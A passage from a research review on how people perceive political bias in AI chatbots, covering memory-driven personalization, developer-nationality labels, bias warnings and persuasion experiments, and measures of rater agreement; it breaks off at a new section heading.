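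To measure the effect on real users instead of invented ones, Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project ran its audit in the accounts of 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension asked each question four times in each account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The repeats let the researchers separate the effect of memory from the ordinary variation in ChatGPT's answers. Two AI judges from different companies rated each answer from −3 (favors the Democratic side) to +3 (favors the Republican side). The researchers did not tell the judges which answers had used memory.

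An answer with memory and one without differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations (roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale) more than two answers without memory did. With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's party. The answers seem to have differed in emphasis, since the researchers found no substantial change in tone or sources.

Some individual changes were much larger. One Democrat in Michigan, whose main concern was protecting democracy, asked about the state's Senate race. The judges scored ChatGPT's reply as neutral with memory off, but with memory on, the reply recommended the Democratic candidate and scored −3, the far end of the scale. The results are preliminary and cover only election questions. They may also understate personalization, because ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

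Personalization of this kind can hide a hostile media effect. Suppose memory moves each answer by *m* points toward the user's side, while partisanship shifts each user's rating by *h* points in the hostile direction. If the answer would otherwise be neutral, and positive numbers favor the right, the ratings are:

**Republican's rating = m − h**

**Democrat's rating = h − m**

If *m* equals *h*, both users mistakenly call the answers they read neutral, so a researcher who surveyed them would find no hostile media effect. If *h* is zero, the Republican correctly reports a right lean and the Democrat a left lean, but a researcher who assumed they had read the same text would conclude that partisans see chatbots as friendly to their own side.

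Partisans can also appear to show hostile perception because they received different answers. One of the Reddit questions in the study by Stray and colleagues was "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" A chatbot that challenges the premise of loaded questions will argue against conservatives who ask this, and against liberals who ask loaded questions of their own. Both groups could then accurately report that the chatbot argues against their side.

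On average, the memory effect in the Princeton audit is smaller than the partisan gap in perception in the headline experiment. Memory would put the answers a Democrat and a Republican receive less than 0.2 points apart on a seven-point scale, while the two groups in the experiment rated neutral headlines 0.5 to 0.9 points apart on an 11-point scale. But a survey that asks people about "ChatGPT" without recording their conversations can't separate perception from personalization in individual cases.

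### An experiment that would decide it

The evidence so far favors the relative hostile media effect. When text is clearly slanted, opposing partisans agree on which way it leans, but their commitments affect how far they think it leans. Partisans have rated near-neutral text as biased in opposite directions, but the only clear example with a machine byline comes from headlines about an unusually divisive politician. In the largest chatbot study, neither side, on average, saw balanced answers as biased against it.

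It is harder to say whether the remaining gap comes from loyalty or from reasonable inference. The 2009 study by Gunther, Miller and Liebhart points to loyalty, because it linked perceived hostility to group identification rather than to extreme opinions. But that study was about news, and opinions are not the same as beliefs about particular facts.

To decide the question, researchers could collect chatbot answers on one issue, such as school vouchers, that range in small steps from strongly for to strongly against. They would recruit committed supporters and opponents and give a random half of each group a short briefing on whether vouchers raise test scores. The briefing should change what some participants believe but not which side they are on. Everyone would then rate the same unlabeled answers and list the arguments they remembered for each side.

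If readers only notice slant, the two sides will give each answer the same rating. If loyalty causes their ratings to differ, the difference will be about the same with or without the briefing. If inference causes it, ratings will change with readers' beliefs, and briefed readers will rate an answer differently from unbriefed readers on the same side. The lists of arguments would show whether people who disagree about an answer's fairness also disagree about what it said.

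A second stage could account for personalization. A Democrat and a Republican would ask the same question from their own accounts, and each would rate both answers without knowing which account had produced which. The difference between one person's ratings of the two answers would measure personalization as that person sees it, and the difference between the two people's ratings of the same answer would measure how differently they perceive it.

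## Whether a developer's nationality changes how the same answer is judged

An American may distrust DeepSeek because its answers seem slanted, or only because the company is Chinese. Researchers can't separate these explanations by watching people use real chatbots, because Chinese and American models answer differently on Chinese politics, as Pan and Xu found. To isolate the effect of nationality, researchers have to tell some people that a model is American and others that the same model is Chinese.

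### One model with two labels

In April 2026, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, varied the stated nationality of a chatbot's developer in a sample of American adults that matched the country's mix of age, sex and ethnicity. Half the participants read about a new chatbot called DiscoveryAI from an American company, and the other half read an otherwise identical description of ZhengheAI from a Chinese company. Both brands were invented, and everyone actually talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

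Each participant first rated their agreement with one of two statements, on a scale from 0 to 100 with no neutral option. The political statement was that some government surveillance is necessary for national security, and the nonpolitical one was that social media makes people stupid. After reading about the chatbot, participants rated how much they trusted it. They then debated the statement for three rounds with the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o and had hidden instructions to argue against their initial position. Afterwards they rated their agreement again and judged how objective the chatbot had been. The researchers dropped 40 people who could not recall the chatbot's name or country, which left 403.

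The questionnaire measured functionality trust and human-like trust. Functionality trust is confidence that a tool is competent and does its job. Human-like trust is confidence that it is honest and has good intentions, such as caring about users' well-being. Human-like trust is more relevant to perceived bias, because a competent source can still be slanted.

Liu and colleagues expected the Chinese label to reduce both human-like trust and trust in the chatbot's competence, and to make the chatbot less persuasive. It reduced only human-like trust, by 0.26 standard deviations. If we pick one person from each group at random, the one who read about the American chatbot will be more trusting in this sense about 57% of the time. Trust in the chatbot's competence was almost identical under the two labels. After the debate, the groups did not differ reliably in how objective they thought the chatbot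 had been.

Under both labels, the chatbot persuaded people. Average agreement with its side of the argument rose from 25 to 36 points out of 100, and the rise did not differ reliably between the labels. The transcripts also showed little sign of hidden resistance. A newer OpenAI model rated each of the participants' 1,209 messages without being told which label the writer had seen. By its ratings, both groups moved toward the chatbot's position at about the same rate and conceded points about equally often. Only 10 messages insulted the chatbot or its origin, and 4 of those went to the "American" chatbot.

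### What "no difference" rules out

An ordinary significance test can't show that a label has no effect. If it finds no difference between two groups, the sample may have been too small. Liu and colleagues therefore added two more tests.

An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a set margin, in either direction. The margin here was 0.28 standard deviations, the smallest effect the study had a good chance of detecting. Passing the test means the true difference is probably smaller than that, though it may not be zero.

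A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 12 for no effect means the results were 12 times more likely if the label makes no difference than if it makes some difference. Someone who started at even odds should end at 12 to 1 in favor of no effect.

| Outcome | Ordinary test (below 0.05 = different) | Equivalence test (below 0.05 = equivalent) | Bayes factor for no effect |
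|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like trust | 0.009 | – | – |
| Trust in competence | 0.976 | 0.003 | 20.1 |
| Perceived objectivity | 0.216 | 0.063 | 9.0 |
| Attitude change, both topics | 0.302 | 0.037 | 12.0 |
| Attitude change, social media | – | Inconclusive | 14.1 |
| Attitude change, surveillance | – | Inconclusive | 3.5 |

These results are better evidence that a Chinese label has no large effect than that it has no effect. The equivalence test's margin of 0.28 standard deviations is wider than the 0.26 drop in human-like trust, the only difference the study found. On the attitude scale, that margin is about 5 points, and the average participant moved about 10. The test can therefore rule out that a Chinese label halves the chatbot's influence, but not that the label reduces it by a fifth.

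The Bayes factors look more impressive, partly because of how the researchers calculated them. For a comparison of two groups, their approximation comes to roughly this:

**Bayes factor for no effect ≈ √n × e^(−t²/2)**

Here *n* is the number of participants and *t* is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. With 403 participants, the factor can't exceed √403, or about 20, its value when the groups don't differ. The factor for trust in competence was close to that limit. For human-like trust, *t* was 2.61, so the formula gives about 0.67, which means the data are only about 1.5 times as likely if the label affects human-like trust as they are if it doesn't. The approximation favors "no effect" when real effects are small, so it overstates the strength of the null results and may understate the evidence for an effect on human-like trust. Still, a single finding with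 such modest support needs to be replicated.

The evidence that nationality has no effect is also weakest for the measure and the topic most relevant to perceived bias. Perceived objectivity, measured by participants' ratings of whether the chatbot had been unbiased, narrowly failed the equivalence test. On surveillance, the more political topic, the Bayes factor for no effect was only 3.5. With about 200 people debating that topic, this implies that the two groups' attitude changes differed by roughly 0.2 standard deviations. Chance could easily produce such a gap, and the transcripts of the same debates showed a difference of only 0.08, with slightly more movement toward the "Chinese" chatbot. But the study doesn't rule out a moderate effect of nationality on political topics.

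A smaller problem is that the study dropped 40 people who forgot the name or country. Judging by the message counts, 222 of the remaining participants saw the Chinese label and 181 saw the American one. A fair coin would produce a split that uneven only about one time in 20. Perhaps people forgot an American origin more easily because they expected it. If so, dropping them removed inattentive people mainly from the American group, and the two groups were no longer quite comparable.

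### Topics on which the label had little to add

A model under Chinese censorship would probably give much the same arguments as an honest one about whether social media makes people stupid, so a careful reader would have little reason to consider the developer's nationality. We would therefore expect a null result on this topic both from people who don't care about nationality and from people who consider it only when it is relevant.

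Readers can also judge a debate argument on its merits, not only by its source. If a chatbot argues that surveillance programs tend to expand beyond their original purpose, readers can think of examples and decide whether the argument is good. If it says that the police attacked first at a protest abroad, most readers can only decide whether to believe it. Information about the source should matter more for factual claims like this, but the experiment mostly tested arguments.

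Liu and colleagues acknowledge that neither topic set American interests against Chinese ones, as a debate about Taiwan or trade would. They also note that GPT-4o was polite throughout and wrote like the American model it is. A chatbot that argued more forcefully or made false claims might have reminded people where it supposedly came from. The brands were also invented, so ZhengheAI had no reputation, unlike DeepSeek. The researchers conclude that labels showing a model's origin may be weak protection against foreign influence. That seems right for subjects like theirs, but a government trying to influence Americans through a chatbot would probably care more about Taiwan than about social media and intelligence, and the label might work better on such subjects.

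The researchers tested whether national feeling strengthens the label's effect. Before the debate, participants filled in a questionnaire on collective narcissism, the belief that one's group is exceptional and that others fail to recognize it. Those who scored higher changed their minds less, but they resisted the American chatbot as much as the Chinese one. This is evidence against the idea that the most defensive nationalists single out a rival's AI. However, collective narcissism is narrower than national identity, and nothing in either debate threatened America's standing.

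Among people who debated surveillance with the "Chinese" chatbot, those who had more trust in its competence beforehand moved further toward its position, while those who had more human-like trust in it moved less. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because people who see a rival's model as sincere also see it as sincerely committed to its makers' values. But they found the pattern in an exploratory analysis after their planned explanation had failed, so it could well be a coincidence.

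The results contrast with those of *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, in which an explicit accusation of partisan bias made ChatGPT less persuasive. This may be because China feels more remote to most Americans than the other party does. A simpler possibility is that readers have to infer a bias from the word "Chinese," whereas the accusation tells them there is one.

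### Corrections from a foreign chatbot

*Their AI Versus Our AI* (2026), an experiment in China, tests whether the hostile media effect extends to chatbots that correct climate misinformation with a geopolitical framing. If a false story claimed that Western countries invented a climate target to hold back Chinese industry, a Chinese reader might take a correction from a Chinese chatbot as information and the same correction from an American one as propaganda.

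The study tests corrections from a foreign and a domestic AI chatbot, each with and without showing its evidence, and includes a control group. If readers rely on nationality because they lack better information, showing the evidence should narrow the gap between how they judge the two chatbots. If national loyalty produces the gap, evidence might not help much, just as it did not reconcile supporters and opponents of the death penalty in the 1979 study.

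The two experiments also differ in how much a rational reader should consider the developer's nationality. Americans could infer little from it about a chatbot's likely views on social media, but Chinese readers can use it to help predict the slant of a claim about China and the West. If these readers respond differently to foreign and domestic corrections, the reason could therefore be reasonable suspicion, hostility or both.

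### Chinese users of DeepSeek and ChatGPT

*Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) surveyed 405 people in mainland China between February and April 2025. All of them had used at least one Chinese and one foreign AI product in the previous three months, so they could compare products from experience. They rated their cognitive and affective trust in DeepSeek and ChatGPT on the same five-point scales. Cognitive trust is confidence in a model's ability and reliability, much like functionality trust in the American study. Affective trust, which resembles human-like trust, is an emotional bond with the model and a sense that it is benevolent.

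The respondents trusted DeepSeek more on both scales. The gap was small for cognitive trust (3.58 against 3.50) and larger for affective trust (3.44 against 3.18). In both countries, a model's origin was more closely tied to people's confidence in its intentions than to their confidence in its ability.

The size of the gap depended on institutional trust, which here meant confidence in the Chinese government and its handling of AI. The table shows estimates for people one standard deviation below and above average in that trust.

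| Trust in the model, from 1 to 5 | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | DeepSeek's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, low institutional trust | 3.36 | 3.38 | −0.02 |
| Cognitive, high institutional trust | 3.81 | 3.62 | 0.19 |
| Affective, low institutional trust | 3.20 | 3.11 | 0.09 |
| Affective, high institutional trust | 3.68 | 3.25 | 0.43 |

Citizens of the same country can draw different conclusions from a developer's nationality. Someone who trusts the government has reason to think DeepSeek safe because officials control it, while someone who lacks that trust has reason to be suspicious. This fits the view that people treat a developer's identity as evidence, and weigh it by what they believe about the institutions behind the developer. It is less obvious why a simple preference for one's own side would nearly disappear among people with low institutional trust, unless they also feel less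 attached to the country.

The survey can't show that nationality caused any of this. DeepSeek and ChatGPT give different answers, and a Chinese user may just prefer how DeepSeek writes Chinese. People in China also usually reach ChatGPT through a mirror site or a VPN, a service that gets around the state's internet restrictions, and anyone who goes to that trouble probably likes foreign technology more than most. Students were also overrepresented in the sample, although Huang and colleagues found DeepSeek's advantage among non-students too. The gap across the whole population could be wider.

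Interviews suggest some reasons for such ratings. Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* reports interviews with 20 regular AI users in Shanghai in early 2025. Seventeen strongly preferred Chinese tools, but few gave technical reasons. A high school teacher preferred Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, to ChatGPT because using it "feels like supporting our own team".

A graduate student used DeepSeek because ChatGPT might pass data to the American government, but trusted ChatGPT more for complaints about the university, since the Chinese government wouldn't find out. A lawyer had asked Chinese models and ChatGPT about the Chinese government's shortcomings. The Chinese models gave stock answers and didn't mention any real flaws, while ChatGPT gave several specific criticisms, so the lawyer trusted it more.

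Twenty people in one city can't tell us how common these attitudes are, but they show that a general preference for domestic AI can coexist with a preference for foreign AI on topics where domestic censorship is likely. The lawyer, at least, had compared the answers and wasn't relying on nationality alone.

### Slanted answers and exposed data

The student and the lawyer both turned to ChatGPT, but the lawyer was worried about bias, specifically what a Chinese model leaves out of its answers, while the student was worried about who might read the data users type in. People can have either worry without the other.

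Worries about bias and worries about data lead to different behavior. A user worried about bias should be wary of a Chinese model's answers about Taiwan but not of its help with a spreadsheet. A user worried about data may be wary of the spreadsheet help instead, because the spreadsheet contains the company's accounts and the question about Taiwan reveals very little. Running a downloaded copy on servers outside China can keep the data away from the developer, but any slant in the weights remains.

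Questions about "trust" can easily mix judgments of fairness with concerns about privacy. The affective trust scale used by Huang and colleagues included a statement about willingness to share work progress, feelings and creative ideas with the chatbot. Someone who thinks American intelligence reads ChatGPT conversations would disagree with that statement even if they found the answers fair. Some of DeepSeek's advantage in affective trust may therefore come from privacy concerns.

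Westerners' willingness to use Chinese models seems to depend heavily on where their data would go. In Artificial Analysis' *AI Adoption Survey* (2025), 55% of 574 respondents would use models from Chinese companies only if they were hosted outside China. Jiang (2025) reports in *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek* that 71% of the survey's American respondents and 87% of its EU respondents were open to using Chinese models, and that more than half in each place insisted on hosting outside China. That condition would do little for people who mainly feared political slant.

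Artificial Analysis surveyed people who already used AI, and more than 40% of them had engineering or other technical jobs. A programmer who wants a model to write code has less reason to care what it would say about Tiananmen Square, so the survey is better evidence about companies choosing software than about citizens looking for political information.

Europeans' distrust over data extends to American companies as well as Chinese ones. TechCentral.ie's *Europeans distrust American and Chinese tech companies over their handling of data* (2026) reports a poll in six EU countries in which 93% did not trust Chinese technology companies to handle personal data responsibly, and 84% did not trust American ones. More people distrust Chinese companies, but the gap is only nine points, and most people distrust both. Asking Europeans only about Chinese AI would make their distrust look far more specific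 to China than it is.

The London consultancy Public First ran a larger poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. According to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, people trusted models from their own country most, followed by models from Japan and then, closely behind, the United States. Chinese models drew both strong trust and strong distrust. Yet in 11 of the countries, the most common view was that China had overtaken the United States in AI capability. Many people seem to consider Chinese models capable without trusting them, like the participants who thought ZhengheAI as competent as DiscoveryAI.

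More than three-quarters of the respondents also thought it important to keep their data inside their own country, so a preference for domestic models may partly be a preference for domestic servers. The ranking doesn't measure how many people expect foreign answers to be slanted. It also doesn't apply to Chinese citizens, because Public First did not poll in China, according to Flanders-China's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*.

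People also trust some regulators more than others. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* reports that, across 25 countries, a median of 53% of adults trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. If trust in institutions affects foreigners' views of AI models as it seems to affect Chinese users' views, many people will be suspicious of a Chinese model before they read any of its answers. This is a guess, because Pew asked about governments, not the models their companies make.

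People's stated trust is also a poor guide to which models they use. The Next Web reports that most of the people who distrusted American models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway. Willingness to try Chinese models had not yet led to many visits to Chinese chatbots either. RAND's *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* estimates that American models received about 93% of global visits to language model websites in August 2025. But counts of website visits don't include use of Chinese models that Western companies run on their own servers, an arrangement many respondents preferred.

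### When a national label should matter

For an American reader, a Chinese label should matter when the question is about Taiwan, because the Chinese government has a stake in the answer, and hardly at all when it is about social media. Liu and colleagues tested topics with little connection to the US-China rivalry, so their null result provides almost no evidence about questions like Taiwan. The corrections in *Their AI Versus Our AI* do concern a geopolitical dispute, but the readers were Chinese. The Shanghai lawyer's habits vary by topic, as expected, but the lawyer was comparing models that gave different answers.

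Strong national identity could make people react more strongly to a label giving the developer's nationality. A patriotic American and an indifferent one have the same evidence about how a Chinese developer behaves, so a stronger reaction from the patriot would point to loyalty. The American experiment found no such difference for collective narcissism, at least on its two topics. The Chinese survey instead measured confidence in government, which need not go with national pride. A proud nationalist may think the officials in charge of AI are incompetent, for example. An experiment that measured both attitudes and then randomly labeled the same answer as Chinese or American could show which of them affects how people judge it.

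A label should also matter more when readers can't judge the content for themselves. In the American experiment, human-like trust differed when participants knew only a name and a country, and after three rounds of debate there was no clear difference in perceived objectivity. These results don't establish that participants came to rely on the conversation instead of the label, because they weren't asked about human-like trust again after the debate. They may have still doubted the "Chinese" chatbot's intentions while finding its arguments fair. *Their AI Versus Our AI* varies how much readers can check more directly, by showing or withholding evidence, although a list of sources helps only readers who are willing to accept them.

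## What perceived bias does to trust, use and persuasion

Americans are harder for a chatbot to persuade after reading that it is biased against their party. Reading that a chatbot came from a Chinese company did not have a noticeable effect. The best evidence for the effect of perceived bias is an experiment by Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison, political scientists at Leiden University, in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. In December 2025 and early January 2026, 2,144 Americans each talked with ChatGPT about an economic belief they held that most academic economists reject.

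### A warning before the conversation

The researchers chose six such beliefs, including that tax cuts pay for themselves, that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, and that every job an immigrant takes is one less for a citizen. Of the people first recruited, 93% held at least one of the six. Participants chose between the misconception and the economists' view, then rated how strongly they agreed with their choice, from 0 to 4. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 argued for the economists' view over three rounds, with instructions to be persuasive but truthful.

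Just before the conversation, each participant saw one of four screens. The first did not mention bias. The second was an undirected note that developers try to reduce bias but no system is perfectly neutral. The third was a light warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the other party, so Republicans read about left-leaning sources and Democrats about right-leaning ones. The fourth, a strong warning, added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the other party, and some facts about him. For example, Republicans read that Altman had donated $200,000 to help reelect Joe Biden, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

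Among people who saw no message about bias, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on average. With the strong warning it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning cut persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The light warning cut it by 23%, which suggests that the material about Altman added little. The undirected note had no detectable effect. Without a message, 34.4% of people gave up the misconception completely, compared with 22.1% with the strong warning. In DiGiuseppe's earlier pilot with 500 Americans, described in *LLMs can Correct Economic Falsehoods When Perceived as Neutral*, an accusation of bias also made the model less persuasive but did not stop it from persuading people.

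ChatGPT had the same instructions whichever screen came first, so a difference in its slant can't explain these results. Republicans and Democrats also read opposite accusations about the same model, and both groups became harder to persuade.

The strong warning changed other attitudes too, though not by much.

| Outcome | Effect of the strong warning, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| How persuasive ChatGPT's arguments seemed | −0.31 |
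| Support for politicians using AI to learn about policy | −0.24 |
| Willingness to use ChatGPT again to challenge one's opinions | −0.20 |
| Trust in AI chatbots to give reliable information | −0.10 |

The effect on trust was the smallest. A randomly chosen person who saw no message would be more trusting than one who saw the warning only about 53% of the time. The trust question was about AI chatbots in general, and people may not change their view of a whole technology because of one paragraph about ChatGPT. The result for use is also narrow, because someone who no longer wants ChatGPT to challenge their politics may still use it to write emails. The researchers also recorded what people said they would do, not what they did.

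### Arguing back

People who hear that a source is biased can stop listening to it, or listen and argue. To find out which had happened, DiGiuseppe and Robison had another OpenAI model compare the conversations in pairs and pick the more argumentative participant. In a separate run, it picked the more dismissive one. Each conversation went through about 30 comparisons per trait, which the researchers turned into scores.

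Participants who saw the strong warning wrote more and argued more, but showed little sign of being more dismissive. This is evidence against disengagement, since someone who had decided to ignore a biased model would have no reason to write longer replies to it. The researchers attribute the extra arguing to motivated reasoning, in which people defend a belief because giving it up would mean yielding to the other side.

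The evidence for a partisan motive is weaker than the evidence against disengagement. A person with no party loyalty would also have reason to question a source after reading that it might be slanted. People who remain unpersuaded also tend to keep arguing, so the failed persuasion may partly cause the arguing, rather than the reverse.

The effect did not differ significantly between Republicans and Democrats, between strong and weak partisans, or between people who disliked the other party a lot and a little. This also suggests that loyalty was not responsible, since we would then expect the most loyal people to resist most. The effect appeared whether or not the misconception matched the party's usual position. However, the researchers planned the sample size around the overall effect, so they could easily have missed moderate differences between these groups.

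An experiment in Britain suggests that people argue back even when a warning has nothing to do with parties. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no disclosure, and a second saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. A third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim of persuading them.

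Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no disclosure, 13.1 with the label alone and 6.3 with the instructions. People who read the instructions reported more counterarguing than those who saw only the label, but they were not significantly angrier. After the two compulsory rounds, those who read the instructions also continued for slightly longer than people who saw no disclosure. Counterarguing increased without any mention of an opposing party, so it is not a sign of partisan loyalty on its own.

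The label probably failed because participants learned nothing new from it. In every group, at least 98% knew that they had been talking to an AI. The undirected note in the American experiment may have failed for the same reason, since most people already know that no system is perfect. They may learn something new from an accusation that names a side.

Perceived bias may also remove an advantage AI has over human persuaders. In research described by Stanford University (2025), Tormala and Lu found that people were more receptive to messages opposing their views when they thought the messages came from AI. These people considered AI better informed than a person, less biased and less intent on persuading them. A warning about party bias undermines the belief that AI is less biased, and disclosing the chatbot's instructions undermines the belief that it is less intent on persuading.

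### Slanted chatbots without a warning

DiGiuseppe and Robison accused an ordinary chatbot of bias, whereas Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, made chatbots biased without telling participants. They gave each of 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats a version of GPT-3.5 instructed to respond as a "radical left" Democrat, a "radical right" Republican or a neutral citizen.

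In one task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and submitted a final version. Democrats and Republicans both moved toward the other party's priorities after a short conversation with a chatbot that leaned that way. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

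The other task covered obscure issues, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, and the Lacey Act, a 1900 law against wildlife trafficking. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the conservative chatbot reduced both parties' support for policies that liberals tend to favor, and the liberal chatbot reduced both parties' support for policies that conservatives tend to favor. The liberal chatbot did not raise support for the liberal policies more than the neutral one did, because the neutral one had already made both parties more favorable to them.

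After both tasks, Fisher and colleagues asked participants whether the AI models had been biased in any way. Among people who had used a slanted model, 54% in each party said yes. The study found no significant difference in how much the models influenced people who noticed the bias and people who did not. If that is right, telling users to watch for bias will not protect them.

There are several reasons to doubt it. People who notice bias may differ from those who don't in ways that also affect how easily they change their minds, and the researchers acknowledge that their sample may have been too small. Their analysis was also poorly suited to the question because it estimated a single effect of noticing bias, in one political direction, across both slanted chatbots. If noticing helps people resist, it should keep them further left when they talk to the conservative chatbot and further right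 when they talk to the liberal one, and these effects would largely cancel out in a single estimate. The tentative finding that people who know more about AI are less easily influenced has the same weakness.

Even so, noticing a slant during a conversation may really have less effect than being told about it beforehand. In the other two experiments, participants who saw a warning knew which way the chatbot was supposed to lean before it made its first argument. Those in the American experiment also had an opinion to defend, whereas most participants in the study by Fisher and colleagues said they knew nothing about the obscure issues. Someone who has just learned what the Lacey Act is may sense that an answer is one-sided without knowing what it leaves out.

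### Choosing a chatbot and believing it

Perceived slant may affect which chatbot people choose more than whether they believe it. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models*, He, Horne and Nevo let 293 Americans choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking chatbot, after showing them examples of the news outlets each would use. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning one, and among conservatives, 64.2% chose the right-leaning one.

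In the researchers' other experiment, 412 people had to use both. Seeing a chatbot as far from their own politics made little difference to whether participants followed its verdicts, except on true headlines that favored the other side. When a chatbot correctly confirmed one of these headlines, trust in the headline rose less if the participant saw the chatbot as politically distant.

Conservatives who picked the chatbot that seemed closer to their politics got slightly less accurate fact-checking on true headlines. The right-leaning chatbot, which could search only right-leaning outlets and fact-checking sites, labeled 80% to 86% of true headlines correctly, compared with 88% to 91% for the left-leaning one.

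### Trust and warranted trust

Whether a fall in trust is good or bad depends on whether the model deserves trust on the question at hand, for instance because its answer is correct. A warning helps people when it makes them resist a slanted model, but harms them when it makes them resist a correct answer.

By this standard, the warnings about ChatGPT mostly did harm, because they left more people believing things that economists reject. The harm is clearest for factual beliefs, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. It is less clear for the belief that a government in financial difficulty should cut its spending as a household must, which is partly a judgment about what governments ought to do. ChatGPT didn't argue for a falsehood in any group of the experiment, so we don't know whether the same warnings would have protected people from one.

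To tell useful caution from general suspicion, researchers need to know how people respond to both correct and wrong answers. A simple measure is:

**discernment = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted**

Suppose a user accepts 80% of a model's correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. One warning makes the user more suspicious of every answer, while another teaches the user to recognize the kind of answer the model gets wrong. In the table, a mistake is rejecting a correct answer or accepting a wrong one.

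| | No warning | General suspicion | Targeted caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Discernment | 20 points | 20 points | 50 points |
| Mistakes per 100 answers, if the model is right 90% of the time | 24 | 40 | 29 |
| Mistakes per 100 answers, if the model is right 50% of the time | 40 | 40 | 25 |

General suspicion does not improve discernment. It leads to many more mistakes with the accurate model and no fewer with the inaccurate one. Targeted caution more than doubles discernment, but a user who applies it still makes slightly more mistakes with the accurate model than a user with no warning, because that model makes so few errors to catch. A warning's value therefore depends on both what it teaches and how often the model is wrong.

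The fact-checking experiments suggest that people start with little ability to tell a chatbot's correct verdicts from its wrong ones. In the first experiment, trust in a true headline rose by 0.93 points on a five-point scale when the chatbot correctly called it true, and fell by 0.96 when the chatbot wrongly called it false, so people followed the wrong verdict about as far as the right one. They did somewhat better with false headlines, where a correct verdict lowered trust by 0.78 and a wrong one raised it by 0.45. But the chatbots probably made their errors on the harder headlines, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to the participants. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign people to a correct or an incorrect answer to the same question, and show half of each group a warning.

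Discernment can't be calculated for a question of value, such as how to set a city budget, because there is no correct answer. We can instead ask whether people would still accept the chatbot's advice if they knew its instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this by showing some participants the instructions. About half the chatbot's influence disappeared, so that half depended on people not knowing what it had been told to do. Some of the lost influence may have been warranted, though. An argument can be sound even when a campaign has ordered a chatbot to make it, and some people may have rejected good arguments because of who was behind them.

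### What makes readers more receptive

If perceived bias comes partly from the text, changing the text should restore some trust, as it did when Westwood, Grimmer and Hall instructed models to be neutral. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Faisal Feroz and Jonas Kunst tested how much the text has to change. After replacing loaded words failed to win over conservatives, they had OpenAI's o3-mini reframe the same ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning news channel. For example, "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" became "Trump's recent stance on the Civil Rights Act viewed as permitting discrimination".

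The researchers showed original and reframed headlines to 176 conservatives and 172 liberals. On seven-point scales, conservatives rated the reframed headlines 0.37 points more trustworthy and 0.34 points less biased. Liberals also trusted the reframed headlines slightly more (0.16 points). Across both groups, reframing made people more willing to consider the article's perspective. The benefit was greatest among people with little trust in the media, perhaps because they had disliked the originals most.

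These are modest gains, and AI models overestimated some of them. Feroz and Kunst had models answer the same questions while posing as the human participants, with matching ages, races and attitudes. In o3-mini's simulated answers, reframing reduced perceived bias by 0.48 points, compared with 0.17 among the humans. The model also overestimated how much more complete the headlines would seem, though its predictions for trust and openness did not reliably differ from the human results. Three of the six models tested wrongly predicted a backlash among liberals. A developer who asks a model whether its own rewrite will seem fairer may therefore get an answer that is too optimistic about conservatives and too pessimistic about liberals.

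It is also unclear how much of the added trust was warranted. A separate group of conservatives compared each original headline with its reframed version, and in 38% of their judgments they said a factual claim had changed, although o3-mini had been instructed not to change any. In the civil rights example, the original states that the policy permits discrimination, while the new version says only that unnamed people see it that way. Readers are right to trust the new headline more if the original exaggerated, but if the original was accurate, they are trusting a vaguer claim because it is easier to accept.

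## Whether judgments of bias can be made reliable

A developer who wants to make a chatbot fairer needs a measure of bias that people on both sides will accept. Different judges should give the same text about the same rating, which researchers call inter-rater agreement. The rating should also be valid, meaning it measures bias rather than, say, how much the judges like the answer.

Judges can agree without being right. If two judges count any mention of a carbon tax as left-wing, they will agree that an answer is left-wing even if it mentions the tax only to criticize it. Judges can also agree within each party while the parties disagree. If ten conservatives all rate an answer −2 (left-leaning) and ten liberals all rate it +1 (right-leaning), a researcher who recruited from only one party would find unanimous agreement and miss the disagreement between parties.

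A simple percentage exaggerates agreement, because even judges who guess will sometimes match. Weighted kappa corrects for this, and it penalizes large disagreements more than small ones:

**weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)**

A kappa of 1 means two judges agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance. Suppose two judges score answers from 0 to 3 and differ by 0.3 points on average. If pairing their scores at random would give an average difference of 1.2 points, kappa is 1 − 0.3/1.2, or 0.75.

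### How the choice of judges changes the verdict

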